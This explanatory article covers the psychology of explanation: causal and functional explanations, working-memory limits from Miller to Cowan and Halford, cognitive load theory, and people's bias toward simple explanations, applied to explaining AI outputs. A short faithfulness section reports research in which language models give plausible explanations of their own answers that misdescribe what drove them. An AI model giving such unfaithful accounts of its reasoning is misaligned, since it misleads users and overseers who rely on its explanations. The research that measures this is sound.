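# Human cognitive limits and what makes an explanation understandable

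## What is an explanation, and what is it to understand one?

An explanation is an answer to a question about why or how something is so. People ask for explanations of fires, illnesses, one another's behaviour and, now, the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An explanation is understandable to a particular person when that person can take it in and use it to predict, decide or learn. Cognitive psychologists have measured how much people can hold in mind at once and which explanations they prefer. Their findings matter to anyone who designs explanations of AI outputs, because the readers of those explanations have the same limits and preferences.

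Take a symptom checker, an AI system that turns a description of symptoms into advice. A woman of 56 enters that her chest feels tight when she climbs stairs, that she has no fever and that she slept badly. The output is "See a doctor today". Three different explanations might come with it:

- A rule: if the user reports chest tightness during exertion and is over 50, the output is "See a doctor today".
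- A list of weights: chest tightness 0.45, exertion 0.25, age 0.20, poor sleep 0.05, no fever −0.05.
- A paragraph of text: "Tightness in the chest during effort can mean that the heart is short of blood. The risk rises with age, so a doctor should examine you soon."

Suppose her brother, who is 44, has the same tightness, and she wonders what the system would output for him. She can see at once that the rule does not cover him, but it doesn't specify the output for people it doesn't cover. The weights show that age affected her output, but she cannot tell from them whether being twelve years younger would change it. The paragraph gives her a reason to worry about him, but not the age at which the advice would change. The explanations are all short, but they let her work out different things.

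Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. The symptom checker's case contains two that readers easily confuse, which are why the system produced its advice and why chest tightness during exertion calls for a doctor. The rule and the weights concern the system's output, while the paragraph concerns medicine and could be entirely true even if the system had produced its advice for some other reason.

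### Causes and patterns

In an influential 1948 account, the philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treated an explanation as an argument that deduces what is being explained from laws of nature and a statement of the conditions. Later philosophers held that to explain something is to identify its causes, or to show that it is an instance of a general pattern. Tania Lombrozo reviewed the psychological evidence in *The structure and function of explanations* (2006) and found support for both later ideas. People's explanations typically cite causes, and their knowledge of general patterns governs which causes they find probable and relevant.

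Her example is a forest fire. Someone who explains the fire by lightning names a cause, but also assumes that lightning can start fires under certain conditions and treats this fire as a case of that regularity. The regularity determines which facts belong in the explanation. It leaves out the presence of oxygen, the thunder that followed the flash, the 22:04 time of the strike, and the fact that it was a Tuesday. An explanation therefore identifies the properties that matter, and a person can apply them to other forests.

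Bob Rehder showed this in an experiment that Lombrozo describes. He invented categories such as the "Kehoe ant" and asked participants whether a property of one item would also hold of another. Without an explanation, participants went by overall similarity. When they read that one feature caused the property, they mostly ignored similarity and extended the property to items that shared that feature. People rely on the cited feature just as readily when it is the wrong one, and Lombrozo warns that explanations built on false beliefs can perpetuate the error.

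Not every answer to "why?" names the event that set things off. Aristotle distinguished four kinds of answer, traditionally called the four causes:

- The efficient cause is what brought the thing about.
- The material cause is the stuff it consists of.
- The formal cause is the kind of thing it is.
- The final cause is its purpose.

Most experiments concern efficient causes, but explanations that cite formal or final causes also sometimes satisfy people. For example, people find it reasonable to say that a carrot is crunchy because it is a carrot. They do not accept that a car has a radio because it is a car, even though they judge crunchiness to be as common among carrots as radios are among cars.

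Purpose explanations look odd, since a purpose seems to lie in the future. Children accept them freely, agreeing for example that mountains are for climbing, but adults are more selective. In a 2006 study summarised in Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Susan Carey gave adults short stories followed by why-questions and candidate answers. Participants accepted a purpose explanation only when they believed the purpose had helped bring the thing about. Explaining a fawn's spots as camouflage passes this test, because spots hid earlier fawns from predators and so spread. "The symptom checker gives this advice in order to be on the safe side" also passes if the designers tuned the system towards caution.

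Purpose explanations let people predict what something will do without knowing how it works. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A person who recognises an alarm clock can predict that pressing certain buttons will produce a noise some hours later, without knowing anything about its circuits. The person is assuming that the clock works as its makers designed it to. For AI systems, that assumption is often in doubt.

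### Understanding as something a person can do

Hempel held that whether something is an explanation depends on objective relations in the world, whoever is listening, but people ordinarily use the word differently. Lombrozo's *Explanation* describes 2014 experiments in which Waskan and colleagues had people read about a scientist's model of gamma-ray bursts in distant galaxies. Participants more readily called the model an explanation when somebody understood it than when somebody might one day understand it or nobody ever could. In a second experiment, over 80% of participants falsely remembered a sentence calling the model an explanation when the scientist in the story understood it, compared with about 50% in the other two versions. Practising scientists made fewer errors but showed the same pattern. Lombrozo notes a possible confound. In the version where the scientist understood the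 model, he had found high-level patterns in his simulations, and the existence of those patterns may have influenced participants, whether or not anyone grasped them.

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018), in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, similarly found that people are more likely to count an utterance as an explanation if it causes understanding in the hearer. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) goes further and starts from what a speaker does for a listener. Its main claim is that several hallmarks of explanation, which earlier theories included in its definition, emerge from the dynamics of conversation.

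*Causal reasoning with mental models* gives criteria for understanding instead of defining it: a person understands something to some degree if they know what causes it and what results from it, can predict it and intervene in it, and can fix it when it goes wrong. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* similarly proposes a rough measure of the depth of understanding, based on the number and variety of questions a person can answer about what would have happened if things had been different.

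Philosophers disagree about whether understanding consists in such abilities or in something that underlies them. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) set out the options in a framework meant for AI systems but drawn largely from work on people. They treat understanding as a relation between a system, which can be a person, and a target. The target should be specified exactly, because the woman with the tight chest might understand the particular advice she received, the symptom checker's behaviour in general, or heart disease, and any one of these without the others.

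On model-based accounts, understanding depends on what the system contains, such as a representation of how the parts of the thing being understood depend on one another. On ability-based accounts, it depends on what the system can do. Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of past measurements and is right on 83% of a set of test questions. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and is right on 76%. LOOK-UP scores higher, but only EQUATION can answer a question about a time that is missing from the table.

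A reader of an explanation can be in either position. The woman may be able to recite the rule about exertion and age without knowing what it implies for her brother. Philosophers call what she lacks "grasping", since a person can know a proposition without seeing what follows from it. Testing her on the case she has already read about would not reveal this gap.

Here, understanding an explanation means being able to use it to predict, to intervene or to handle new cases. Experimenters can test this ability, though a good score is only evidence of it. Two tests recur in research on AI. In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person says whether, or how, a change to the input would change the output.

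People often feel that they have understood an explanation. Researchers can ask them to rate this feeling, but Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier work that it does not reliably indicate actual understanding.

Two kinds of memory limit what a reader can do with an explanation. Working memory is the small store in which a person keeps and manipulates information during a task. Long-term memory is the large, lasting store of what the person already knows. "Lightning started the fire" is a complete explanation only because the hearer's long-term memory supplies the rest. A hearer who did not know that lightning can start fires would need a longer explanation and have to put its parts together in working memory. Causal structure may make that easier. *Analogy, explanation, and proof* conjectures that causal relations organise an explanation into meaningful parts that a person can hold in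 working memory along with the relations themselves.

### The forms of explanation for AI outputs

Designers of AI systems can choose from a handful of forms of explanation. The symptom checker's rule is an if-then condition, and longer explanations of this kind list several conditions. Rules are convenient because anyone can apply them to a new input and compare the result with the system's output.

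Weights measure how much each part of the input counted. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to compute them for text. One is to delete or mask a word and measure how far the output shifts. Another is to fit a simple model that imitates the complex one on inputs close to a single case. A third, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, calculates what each word contributes when added to different combinations of the others. Users often see the weights as highlighting on the text. Separate weights cannot show that two parts of the input mattered jointly, for example that tightness counts only when it comes with exertion. Researchers have responded with scores for pairs of words or phrases, which give the reader more to combine.

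A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change, for example, "Had you been under 50, the advice would have been to see a doctor this week." It directly answers only one what-if question. An explanation by example shows the user other cases, such as three earlier users with similar symptoms who received the same advice, and the user has to work out what the cases have in common.

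Free text is the most familiar form of explanation, and language models produce it easily. Sun distinguishes systems that generate the answer first and then explain it, systems that generate the explanation first and base the answer on it, and systems that learn to generate both together. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model generates before its answer, also counts as a free-text explanation, although researchers introduced it to improve the answers rather than to explain them.

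### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the system did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The symptom checker's paragraph is plausible, and a cardiologist would agree with it. But if the system gives the same advice to everyone over 50, whatever their symptoms, the paragraph is unfaithful.

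An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting is unrelated to the system's process. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it must depart from the system's actual process somewhere, and it is more sensible to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

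Later researchers have tried to put a number on that. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. If a model gives different answers for two heart patients who differ only in age, its explanation ought to mention age. The observer sees the model's answer for one case and predicts its answer for a similar one, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

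(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An observer whose accuracy rises from 70% to 79% has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' explanations of their own answers scored between 11% and 37%. The imaginary highlighter would fail this test, because the observer has to predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. The observers were also language models, so the result shows that the explanations contain usable information, but not how much of it a person could extract.

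Being able to predict a model's outputs also doesn't mean seeing the process behind them. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy. Sun found that training a model to do better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness did not consistently improve its scores on others.

An explanation can also be easy to understand and still mislead the reader. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues examined led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered that the car should continue, explaining that with equal numbers on each side, the principle was to take no active measures. A reader can easily follow this explanation and would predict the same answer if the men and women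 were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, the model answered that the car should swerve.

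## How much can a person hold in mind and combine at once?

To apply an explanation to a new case, a reader has to combine several pieces of information. The woman with the tight chest needs the rule's conditions, her brother's age and symptoms, and whatever she has already concluded about him. Psychologists have measured how many separate items people can hold in working memory and how many variables they can relate in a single step. The limit on relating variables matters more for explanations, but psychologists first studied the limit on holding items, and their most famous estimate of it is seven items.

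### Miller's seven

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) discussed two kinds of experiment that both produced numbers near seven. One kind tested how well people can identify a single stimulus from a known set. Listeners heard one tone at a time and responded with the number assigned to it. They never confused the tones when the set had two or three, but often did when it had five or more.

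Miller used bits to measure how well listeners could identify pitches. One bit is the information a person needs to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number of alternatives. Listeners reached a limit of about 2.5 bits, or roughly six pitches. The limit was about five levels for loudness and four for saltiness, while people could tell apart 10 to 15 positions of a pointer on a line. The average across all the qualities Miller reviewed was about 6.5 categories.

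The other kind of experiment tested immediate memory by having people hear a list once and repeat it. The number of items mattered far more than the information in them. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so a person who can repeat seven digits retains about 23 bits. If memory also had a fixed limit in bits, the same person could repeat only two or three words from a set of 1,000, which carry about 10 bits each, but about 23 binary digits, which carry one bit each. People actually repeated about five words and about nine binary digits.

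Miller concluded that these are different limits that happen to lie near the same number, which he suspected was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". He used seven as the theme of his lecture and did not present it as a constant of the mind or as advice on how long a list should be.

His more lasting idea was the chunk, a group of items that a person's prior knowledge lets them treat as one unit. Someone learning Morse code first hears every dot and dash separately, then letters, and eventually words and phrases. The number of chunks the learner can hold stays about the same, but each one contains more.

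Grouping items into chunks takes practice. In one demonstration, Sidney Smith taught volunteers to rename groups of three binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0, which shortens a string of 18 digits to six. After five or ten minutes of study, the volunteers could repeat longer strings than before, but the gain was smaller than expected. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Miller attributed the volunteers' small gain to the fact that the translation has to be almost automatic, because otherwise a person loses the next group while still working out the last one. A reader who has to use a new abbreviation two lines after first seeing it faces much the same problem.

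### Three to five chunks

A reader who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA in the string CIAFBINSA has three chunks to remember, while a reader who has never heard of these American agencies may have nine, one for each letter. The number of chunks in a text therefore depends on what the reader already knows.

*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with other chunks in use. CIAFBINSA doesn't quite fit this definition, because the CIA, FBI and NSA all deal with security, and a reader who forgets one might guess it from the other two. Cowan noted the same problem with his own example, which strung together FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

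His main claim was that seven is too high. When people repeat a list, they usually rehearse it silently and group the items as they go, so the number of digits they recall is larger than the number of chunks they hold. When experimenters prevent rehearsal and grouping, the average falls to between three and five chunks. Cowan identified four kinds of evidence for this lower limit:

- Experimenters overload people with more than they have time to group, for example by briefly showing a large array of letters.
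- Experimenters block rehearsal, for example by having people repeat a single word aloud while they take in the list.
- Performance changes abruptly at about four items. People judge the number of a few dots quickly and accurately, but become slower and make more mistakes when there are more.
- The limit appears indirectly, for example when people recalling a long list produce it in groups of about four.

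Cowan also excluded several kinds of experiment. Nonsense words make capacity look too small, because each word may consist of several unfamiliar pieces. Dots in a symmetrical pattern make it look too large, because people see the pattern as one object. He also ruled out tasks in which people must process items while storing them, and tasks in which the display stays in view while they answer. If the display stays in view, people can report the items they have in mind and then look back at it for more.

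Cowan acknowledged a weakness in his case, which is that few researchers had measured chunks directly. He inferred from the conditions of each experiment that people had not grouped the items, then took the similarity of the results as support for that inference. He also listed seven opposing views, including that each type of material has its own limit and that no special short-term store exists. Researchers have continued to disagree about the number. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments to compare Cowan's four-unit model with Juan Pascual-Leone's seven-unit model.

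### Why the limit exists

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why working memory holds so little. The first is decay, in which memories fade within seconds unless a person refreshes them, and there is only time to refresh a few. The second is a limited resource shared by everything a person holds or processes. Some versions of this account divide the resource into a fixed number of slots, and others let a person spread it more thinly over more items. The third is interference, in which memories disrupt one another rather than fading by themselves or competing for a resource.

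Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016), in *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, compared how well decay, a shared resource and interference explain a common set of findings about working memory. For example, memory becomes less accurate as a list grows, mental work between learning a list and recalling it makes recall worse, and people who do well on one test of working memory tend to do well on others. The researchers rejected decay, at least for verbal material. They judged that a shared resource remains possible but fits several findings badly, and that interference explains the evidence best, though it has difficulties.

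If decay were the cause of forgetting, a slow reader of the symptom checker's five weights would forget the first weight before reaching the last. If interference is the cause, she is more likely to mix up similar decimals, however fast she reads.

The typical error is to mix things up. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. People made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words that had not been on it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged. Oberauer proposes that capacity limits memory for the temporary links between words and their places, called bindings, and not memory for the words themselves. A reader of the weights could likewise remember that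 0.20 and 0.25 were among them, but not which one went with age.

*Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2025) offers another reason for a small capacity, based on a computer model of two parts of the brain. In the model, the prefrontal cortex holds items in separate stores, and the basal ganglia learn from reward which items to store, where to put them and which store to read later. The model received a series of coloured bars at different angles, then one of those angles, and had to reproduce the colour of the bar at that angle.

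One version of the network could merge a new colour with a similar one it was already holding. This freed a store but made both colours less precise. Soni and Frank compare it to remembering to buy dairy products, bread and fruit instead of milk, cheese, bread, oranges and bananas. The network learned to merge more often as the number of bars grew.

Merging was an obvious advantage when there were more bars than stores, but it also helped when every bar could have had its own store. With four bars to remember, a network with eight stores that could not merge was precisely right no more often than a network with two stores that could. The larger network tended to read from two or three stores at once, which mixed wrong colours with the right one. It had too many combinations of storing and reading to learn from, because after a success or failure it was hard to determine which choice had been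 responsible.

Soni and Frank suggest that the limit on working memory may therefore be computational rather than anatomical. Their evidence comes from simulated networks that had to learn the task from scratch. The merging also differs from the chunking in CIAFBINSA, because two blues that merge lose detail, whereas a reader who recognises "FBI" can recover all three letters.

*Awareness as the heart of working memory* (Allen, Baddeley and Hitch, 2026) revises the best-known model of working memory. Baddeley and Hitch originally proposed separate stores for speech and images, and a central executive that directs attention. Baddeley later added an episodic buffer, which combines material from these stores with perception and long-term memory. The 2026 review renames it the awareness buffer and makes it the focal point of the system, because it holds what a person is conscious of and can work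 on.

The review also covers experiments in which people learned that some coloured shapes were worth more than others. They remembered the valuable shapes better and the rest worse, but the total stayed the same. Emphasising one part of an explanation could likewise make the other parts harder to remember, which matters if the reader needs all of them. The British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory* warns practitioners not to assume that too much information is fine as long as some of it is in words and some in pictures. On Cowan's theory, the overall limit applies even to a mixture of the two.

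### From storing to combining

A person can remember four words without doing anything with them, but to understand an explanation they usually have to combine its parts. To work out the advice for her brother, the woman has to relate his age to his symptoms and both to the output.

In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues proposed measuring this demand by relational complexity, the number of variables a person must consider together because the problem cannot be split into smaller steps. "She is over 50" involves one variable, her age. "She is older than her brother" involves two, her age and his. The relation between speed, distance and time involves three.

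*Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways people can reduce the complexity of a task. They can segment it into parts and deal with them one after another, or they can chunk several variables into one. A speedometer, for example, chunks distance and time into the position of a needle, so a driver can read the speed without thinking about either. But the driver temporarily loses access to the relations between the chunked variables. The needle shows the current speed, but not how the speed would change if the same journey took twice as long. A symptom checker that displays only "risk: high" is similarly easy to read, but it doesn't show how the variables behind the risk are related.

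The number of variables that people can relate grows during childhood. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two, most five-year-olds can relate three, and young adults reach a limit at four.

The evidence for a limit of four variables in adults includes an experiment by Halford and three colleagues, reported in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They needed problems that people could not easily break into parts, so they chose statistical interactions. An interaction means that the effect of one variable depends on another. If exertion makes chest tightness more worrying in older people than in younger ones, exertion and age interact. If the size of that difference also depends on whether the person smokes, the interaction is three-way.

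The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with such data. They received bar graphs with incomplete descriptions, which they had to complete to match the graphs.

The table illustrates the difficulty with made-up urgency scores that a symptom checker might give for chest tightness at rest and during effort. The example is not one of Halford's items.

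| | No family history: rest | No family history: effort | Family history: rest | Family history: effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, under 50 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 40 |
| Non-smoker, 50 or over | 30 | 60 | 35 | 70 |
| Smoker, under 50 | 30 | 50 | 35 | 60 |
| Smoker, 50 or over | 40 | 90 | 45 | 95 |

A three-way item needs only the two columns for people with no family history of heart disease:

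- Effort raises the score more in people of 50 or over than in younger people. This age difference is (larger/smaller) among smokers than among non-smokers.

Among non-smokers, effort adds 10 points for the younger group and 30 for the older, a difference of 20. Among smokers, it adds 20 and 50, a difference of 30, so the answer is "larger".

A four-way item needs the whole table:

- Effort raises the score more in people of 50 or over, and this age difference is larger among smokers. Smoking enlarges it by (more/less) in people with a family history than in people without one.

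Without a family history, smoking enlarges the age difference by 10 points, from 20 to 30. With a family history, smoking enlarges it by only 5, from 20 to 25, so the answer is "less". Anyone can reach this answer by segmentation, doing one subtraction at a time and writing down each result before going on to the next. It is much harder to look at the scores and grasp the whole pattern at once.

Halford and colleagues found that participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. The University of Queensland's press release about the experiment, *How much information is too much information?* (2005), quotes a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On five-way interactions, participants did no better than chance.

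People therefore struggle at four, which is about where performance breaks down. The sample was small and the experiment used only one type of problem, but the participants were used to reading such graphs, so there is little reason to expect the general public to do better. Halford went further in the press release and said that nobody could understand a five-dimensional world. The experiment cannot support that claim, since mathematicians routinely work with five dimensions by using notation that lets them take one step at a time.

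He also warned that people under too much load may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves out parts of it. This would be a serious problem for explanations, because a reader who drops one variable still reaches an answer and has no sign that she left something out.

### Relations in a graph with four bars

A person may relate far fewer than four variables when nobody points out which ones to relate. Boger and Franconeri tested this with very simple bar graphs in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph* (2024). One graph showed the heights of two children, Charlie and River, at ages 10 and 12. It had only four bars, but they showed River as shorter at 12 than at 10.

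Participants could study the axes for as long as they liked before the bars appeared. They then had 15 seconds to look for interesting patterns. Afterwards they described what they had noticed and said whether they had seen the improbable one. Boger and Franconeri excluded anyone who also claimed to have seen a pattern that was not there.

Each participant saw one of two arrangements of the same data. The bars that formed the improbable pattern were next to each other in one arrangement and apart in the other. The table shows the share of participants who missed the pattern.

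| Improbable pattern | Bars apart | Bars together |
|---|---|---|
| A larger meal has fewer calories | 54% | 24% |
| A phone battery lasts longer under a harder task | 58% | 32% |
| A child shrinks (three ages, six bars) | 46% | 13% |
| A child shrinks (two ages, four bars) | 44% | 0% |

Both arrangements had the same number of bars, so the amount to remember cannot explain the difference. Most people reported the pattern when its bars were next to each other, so it was not too dull to mention. Boger and Franconeri conclude that people compare only a few pairs of bars, and that position influences which pairs they compare. Four values allow six comparisons between pairs, as well as overall trends and interactions. One theory of vision that Boger and Franconeri cite holds that a person can judge only one such relation at a time.

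The tasks were different, which may explain the apparent conflict with Halford's limit of four. Halford's experienced participants had a sentence that directed them to a particular relation, while Boger and Franconeri's had 15 seconds to find one themselves. This suggests that four is a limit for people who know what they are looking for. A reader given only the numbers may never make the important comparison, even if she could easily have understood it.

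### Cognitive load theory

In the 1980s, the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop cognitive load theory, a theory of instruction based on these limits. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory. The theory's central idea is element interactivity, the extent to which a learner must process the elements of a task together to understand it. A student can learn that *chien* is French for "dog" without knowing the word for "cat", so a vocabulary list has low interactivity even if it is long. An equation with three terms has high interactivity, because changing one term affects the rest. Commenting on Halford's work, Sweller agreed that the number of interacting variables is a good measure of how demanding a task is.

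Cognitive load theory divides load by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the interacting elements in the material, given what the learner already knows. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. Better presentation can remove extraneous load, but lowering intrinsic load requires simplifying the task, dividing it up or teaching the learner more.

Split attention is a common source of extraneous load. It occurs when people must hold one piece of information in mind while they look elsewhere for another to combine with it. Rohani Tarmizi and Sweller (1988) found that geometry students gained little from worked solutions printed separately from the diagram, and more from solutions integrated into it. A graph with a separate legend also splits attention, so Boger and Franconeri labelled their bars directly.

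How many interacting elements a text contains depends on the reader. Suppose a doctor writes: "Troponin normal, but pain began only an hour ago. Repeat in three hours." A patient who wants to know why she needs a second test has to relate five things:

- Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood.
- The level can take hours to rise far enough for a test to detect it.
- The start of the pain may mark the start of the damage.
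- Her pain began an hour ago.
- Her test result was normal.

The note supplies only the last two. The patient has to find out or guess the other three, then combine all five to see why a normal result isn't reassuring yet. To a cardiologist, the note describes one familiar situation, a test done too early. The five elements have become a single chunk, which the cardiologist can unpack if asked.

Such counts are estimates. *Planning Following Stroke* points out that an analyst has to know how people perform a task, including how they divide it into steps. The patient could first work out that the test came too early and then consider what a normal result means, so she would never have to relate all five elements at once.

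Spelling out the missing facts would help the patient but might hinder the cardiologist. In what researchers call the expertise reversal effect, help that benefits novices can become useless or harmful as they learn more. Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and Sweller demonstrated it in 1998 with trainees in electrical trades. Beginners learned more from wiring diagrams with built-in explanatory text. As the trainees gained experience, the advantage disappeared, and eventually they did better with the diagram alone. The usual explanation is that experts cannot easily ignore the additional text and use working memory to match it with what they already know.

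The effect means that no single level of detail is best for a mixed audience. It also makes experts poor judges of whether an explanation is easy enough for beginners, since they no longer experience its elements as separate.

Critics of cognitive load theory object to how researchers measure load. Most researchers ask people to rate it in a questionnaire. On a widely used scale that Fred Paas introduced in 1992, learners rate their mental effort from 1 to 9. Later questionnaires ask separately about different types of load, but it is doubtful whether learners can tell the types apart. Someone who doesn't understand a page may not know whether the subject is hard or the writing is bad, and rewriting the page would help only if the writing is bad.

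In a 2022 meta-analysis, Felix Krieglstein and colleagues examined four common questionnaires. They found satisfactory internal consistency, meaning that people gave similar answers to questions about the same type of load. The ratings were related to learning broadly as the theory predicts, but the relations among the types of load partly contradicted the theory. Consistent answers do not prove that a scale measures what its name suggests, so ratings labeled "intrinsic" and "extraneous" deserve more caution than ratings of overall effort.

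Without an independent measure of load, the theory can also become circular. If one version of a text leads to worse learning, a researcher can always say afterwards that its extraneous load must have been higher. Experiments that vary the presentation and then test what people learned avoid much of this problem, because their results on split attention and expertise reversal stand even if nobody can measure the load that supposedly explains them.

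### Explanations that stay on the page

The experiments Miller drew on do not support limiting a menu, a slide or a list of reasons to seven items, although designers often cite him for this rule. His figures for memory come from people who heard a list once and had to repeat it. Readers of a written explanation can look back at the second item when they reach the eighth. Cowan's work does not support a limit of four items either, because he excluded tasks in which the display stays in view.

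The limit still applies when the material stays in view. Oberauer and colleagues see reasons to believe that it also restricts how much of the information around them people can make available for processing at once. Halford's participants could consult graphs and still could not interpret five-way interactions. Because the limit applies to what a reader must combine at one time, the length of a text is a poor guide to whether it exceeds the limit, although length may affect users of AI systems in other ways.

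Suppose the symptom checker's rule had nine conditions, and the output was "See a doctor today" only if all nine were true. To apply the rule to her brother, the woman could check the conditions one at a time and stop at the first that failed. She would only need to keep in mind the current condition and the fact that the earlier ones were true.

The sentence "Effort raises the score more in older people, especially smokers, but smoking matters less to this difference if there is a family history" is much shorter than nine conditions, but it relates four variables to the score, and a reader cannot deal with them one by one. Two separate explanations, one for people with a family history and one for people without, would be longer, but each would leave her only three variables to combine.

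## What makes people judge one explanation better than another?

People who can follow several explanations of the same thing still prefer some to others. In 1993, the psychologists Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman who felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. One explanation was that she was pregnant. The other was that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a stomach virus. Participants rated pregnancy as the better and more probable explanation.

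An explanatory virtue is a property that leads people to rate an explanation more highly. Pregnancy, as an explanation for a set of symptoms, seems to have two such virtues. It is simple, because one cause replaces three separate causes, and broad, because it accounts for all the symptoms.

But participants who cared only about probability would have produced the same result, as Lombrozo (2007) pointed out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*. If Cheryl had a 10% chance of having each of the four conditions, independently of the others, the chance of pregnancy would be 10%, and the chance of the other three together would be 0.1%. To test whether people value simplicity itself, an experimenter has to make the simpler explanation less probable than the alternative.

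### One disease or two

Lombrozo studied this with imaginary diseases, so that participants could not rely on what they already believed. The participants were students, who played doctors on the planet Zorg, which has 750 inhabitants. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. Nothing else causes either symptom. The students chose the explanation for Treda's symptoms that they found most satisfying.

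When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the explanation. When asked why, 39% of these students said it was more probable, another 39% said one disease was enough, and only 17% mentioned simplicity.

In the main experiment, 144 students also read how many aliens had each disease. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50 of the 750 aliens, but the figures for the other two diseases differed between groups. One group read that 268 had Morad's disease and 280 had a Humel infection. If those two diseases are independent, about 100 aliens have both, twice as many as have Tritchet's syndrome. Two-thirds of this group still chose Tritchet's syndrome.

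Another 108 students had to judge how common each disease was from screens of individual aliens testing positive or negative for it, without seeing totals. The table shows the share of students who chose the single disease in each experiment.

| Odds of the single disease against the pair | Students given totals | Students shown individual cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
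| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

In both experiments, most students gave up the one-disease answer only when the pair was ten times as likely. Fewer chose the single disease as the pair became more probable, so they were taking the figures into account. Lombrozo's statistical analysis of the main experiment suggests that they gave the figures about the right weight but began as if the simpler explanation were about four times as likely, before seeing any evidence. When the single disease was half as likely as the pair, this bias would change the odds from 1 to 2 against it to 4 to 2 in its favor, which matches the two-thirds of students who chose it.

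Few students seem to have calculated the probability of the pair, although most could have. In the main experiment, the 69% who correctly solved a separate problem requiring the same calculation were hardly more likely than the others to choose the pair. In another experiment, Lombrozo told students how many aliens had each combination of diseases, and only 17% chose the single disease. Among students who had to work this out from the same base rates, 61% had chosen it.

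The choice of explanation also seems to have affected memory. The students who had watched individual cases later estimated how common each disease was. In the group for which the pair was twice as likely, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, and the others at 8%. The true figure was about 7%. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (Lombrozo, 2016) describes later experiments in which the distortion was greater when participants chose an explanation before recalling the frequencies, which suggests that explaining contributed to it.

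### The probabilities worked out

Suppose a patient has a rash and a cough. Disease A causes both and has a base rate of 0.002, meaning that 0.2% of people have it. Disease B causes only the rash and disease C only the cough. B and C are independent, and each has a base rate of 0.05. As on Zorg, each disease always causes its symptoms, and nothing else causes them.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to compare the two explanations:

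posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare how probable the explanations are before the symptoms are known, and the posterior odds compare how probable they are afterward. The likelihood ratio compares how probable each explanation makes the symptoms.

1. The prior probability of having both B and C is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.
2. The prior odds of the pair against A are 0.0025 ÷ 0.002 = 1.25.
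3. Both explanations make the symptoms certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1.
4. The posterior odds are 1.25 × 1, or 1.25 to 1 in favour of the pair.

Among 10,000 people, about 25 have both B and C, and 20 have A. The two-cause explanation is therefore slightly more likely.

Many people would still choose A. A fourfold bias would turn odds of 4 to 5 against A into 16 to 5 in its favour, and about three-quarters of people would then choose it. The mistake is easy to make because the comparison depends on a number, 0.0025, that is missing from the problem. Finding A more satisfying is not an error, since a satisfying explanation need not be probable, but treating the patient for A on that basis would be.

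### What counts as simple

Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes in an explanation. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), Pacer and Lombrozo compared this measure with the number of causes that the explanation leaves unexplained. Ockham's razor is the principle, associated with the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, that one should not assume more than necessary.

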